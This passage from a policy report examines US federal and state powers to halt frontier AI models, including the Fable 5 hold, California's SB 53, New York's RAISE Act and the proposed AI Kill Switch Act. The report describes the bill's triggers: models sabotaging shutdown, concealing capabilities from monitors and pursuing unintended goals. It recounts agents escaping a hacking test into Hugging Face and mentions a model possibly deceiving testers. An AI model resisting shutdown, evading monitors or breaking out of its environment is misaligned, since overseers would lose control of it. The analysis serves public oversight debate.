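Anthropic made several promises and trained a new classifier. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls, as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), puts more weight on Anthropic's promises. The company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short.

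It is unclear which of these decided the matter. The June order came with no public condition for lifting it, so Anthropic had to negotiate its removal. If CAISI really thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is fair to ask why the government didn't have CAISI check them before the recall.

### Holds without published criteria

Critics say the administration has held back releases without publishing its criteria, and the events of June support them. On the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who those partners were. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The framework for the voluntary review wasn't due until August, and the executive order has no criteria for choosing trusted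 partners.

OpenAI could legally have refused, but the request was only partly voluntary. Two weeks earlier, the same administration had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw a model, which must have made refusal less attractive.

A hold without published criteria may still be wise, since officials may know about a threat that they can't discuss. But developers then don't know in advance what to fix, and outsiders can't tell a security decision from a political one. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon before the Fable order. There is no public evidence that the clash influenced Lutnick, but a published standard would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion that it did.

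Some European lawmakers called the U.S. government's control over access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

### What the states can do

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and release a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

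New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a brake than any other measure in either state, because it would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law leaves out this ban.

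Neither California's law nor New York's lets the state stop a model. In California, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A state could ask a court for an injunction under its general consumer-protection law, but that would be slow and uncertain.

SB 53 makes company policies somewhat more binding, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, for example by continuing past a threshold where it promised to halt. However, a $1 million fine is very little to a frontier developer, and a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

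### Who could stop what under the proposals

The main federal proposals differ in what the government could stop and when.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A running model, after an incident | Secretary of homeland security | House bill, in committee |
| Sanders and Casar bills | Training above 10²⁵ calculations, until a federal review process exists | Congress, in the law itself | Senate and House bills, in committee |
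| Anthropic's framework | Release of a dangerous model | A federal authority | Company proposal |
| Amodei's November principles | Training, internal deployment and release | A regulator | Company proposal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing directly | CAISI would test but not block | Company proposal |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most developed of these. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers any AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

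Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a model down. The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
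- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and officials would then verify that it had done so. The government would have no means of stopping a model directly. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

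As drafted, the bill might not cover the incident that its supporters cite most often, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test at the time, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents left the test environment. But some of the models were experimental, and the bill covers only systems that a company already sells. The secretary could widen the definitions by rule.

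The other triggers are very broad. An agent that alters a safety restriction without permission meets the definition of a loss of control, even if nobody is harmed. The secretary's response must be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a model over a trivial case. The bill doesn't specify when an order must end, which was also a problem with the Fable letter.

Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

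Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government act earlier, before a dangerous model reaches the public. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results and hire at least one independent evaluator. The government could "block or deter" a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to worldwide revenue. The framework doesn't mention blocking training, but Amodei's November outline does, and it adds internal deployment and the waiting period discussed earlier. This change is substantial because many of the year's incidents involved models that were still in training or testing.

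OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most powerful models, along with audits and whistleblower protections. But a company could release a model that failed, so under this report's definition the tests are a required measurement, not a brake. They would still be useful, because a chief executive who released such a model would have to defend the decision afterwards, perhaps in court.

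Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House have introduced companion bills that would go much further and pause training above 10²⁵ calculations until a federal safety and review process is running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, so the pause would cover far more models than the few at the frontier.

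### The case against a stop power

Trump is the most immediate obstacle to these bills, any of which he can veto. The Associated Press reports that he sees AI as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market, and has objected to anything that could hinder the industry. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united party would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports some interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

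His position is less absolute than it sounds, because his administration halted Fable 5 by letter. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the government should need a statute, with stated grounds and a right of appeal, to halt a model.

Companies have most often cited competition with China. They told the administration that compulsory testing would slow them down while Chinese developers faced nothing similar, and that it would set a precedent for the government acting as gatekeeper. A short review looks tolerable if Chinese models are six to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates. A 30-day wait would use up 8% to 16% of that lead, or less if the company was still doing its own tests during those days. A 90-day wait would be much more serious, using up 25% to 50%. Moran responds that AI will and should keep advancing, and that "stewardship means making sure humans keep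 the capability to control the technology", as quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to order a model stopped quickly enough to counter a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about incidents like July's. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to conclude that its own agents were responsible, and the bill would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident. A federal order makes more sense for a model that keeps causing harm after its developer has refused to stop it.

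Reason also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That is unfair, at least to the drafters, because the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Thierer's better point is that companies may treat whatever the government requires as enough, and stop "competing on safety". A related fear is that large firms will shape the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a plan for federal law, and each can propose requirements it already meets. Revenue thresholds would spare small developers the cost of complying. The Kill Switch Act also raises the concern less than a testing regime would, because it mainly requires companies to be able to turn off their own products.

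The most serious objection is that an administration could use a stop power against companies it dislikes. According to Tom's Hardware, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute feared that even the voluntary order could be used this way. The Kill Switch Act's broad triggers increase the risk, since a determined official could probably find an agent that had exceeded its instructions.

But the danger exists even without a new law, because the government can already use export controls to stop a model. The Fable order came in a private letter, without technical details or a published standard. Anthropic objected to that process but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A well-drafted law could make misuse harder if it also stopped officials from using export controls instead. The Kill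 Switch Act would leave those controls in place, so it would give the government a second way to stop a model without limiting the first.

### A gate needs people to run it

Some advocates want Congress to make the voluntary review compulsory. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for this on the day Trump signed the order, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The value of a compulsory review would be limited by how well the responsible agency tests the models.

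The releases of autumn 2026 show how much work this might involve. If the government had needed the full 30 days before each major release by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it would have been testing GPT-6 Astra from 4 August, Claude Opus 5.5 from 23 August and Gemini 4 Argon from 31 August. For the first few days of September, it would have been testing all three at once, not counting any models from Meta or xAI.

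If the agency falls behind on testing, the consequences depend on whether a company needs its approval to release a model. If the company can release the model once the 30 days have passed, an overworked agency will delay the release and write a thin report. If the company has to wait for approval, the backlog will hold up every developer, including the careful ones, and officials will come under pressure to approve models they have barely examined. Requiring approval is safer, but only if the agency has enough staff to examine models properly and without long delays.

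CAISI has a "significant concentration of technical expertise", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and it tested Fable 5's revised safeguards within 18 days. That test covered one set of safeguards after a specific complaint. Judging whether an unfamiliar model might deceive its testers is much harder, and Apollo couldn't draw a firm conclusion about Astra after three days. Blocking training would require even more of officials, because they would have to follow a run in progress.

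Anthropic's framework would spread the work by having independent evaluators review each developer's tests. Government and industry would make sure the evaluators have enough money and access. This is sensible, but the developer would choose and hire the evaluator. The agency would still need people skilled enough to recognize a weak review and confident enough to block a release because of it.
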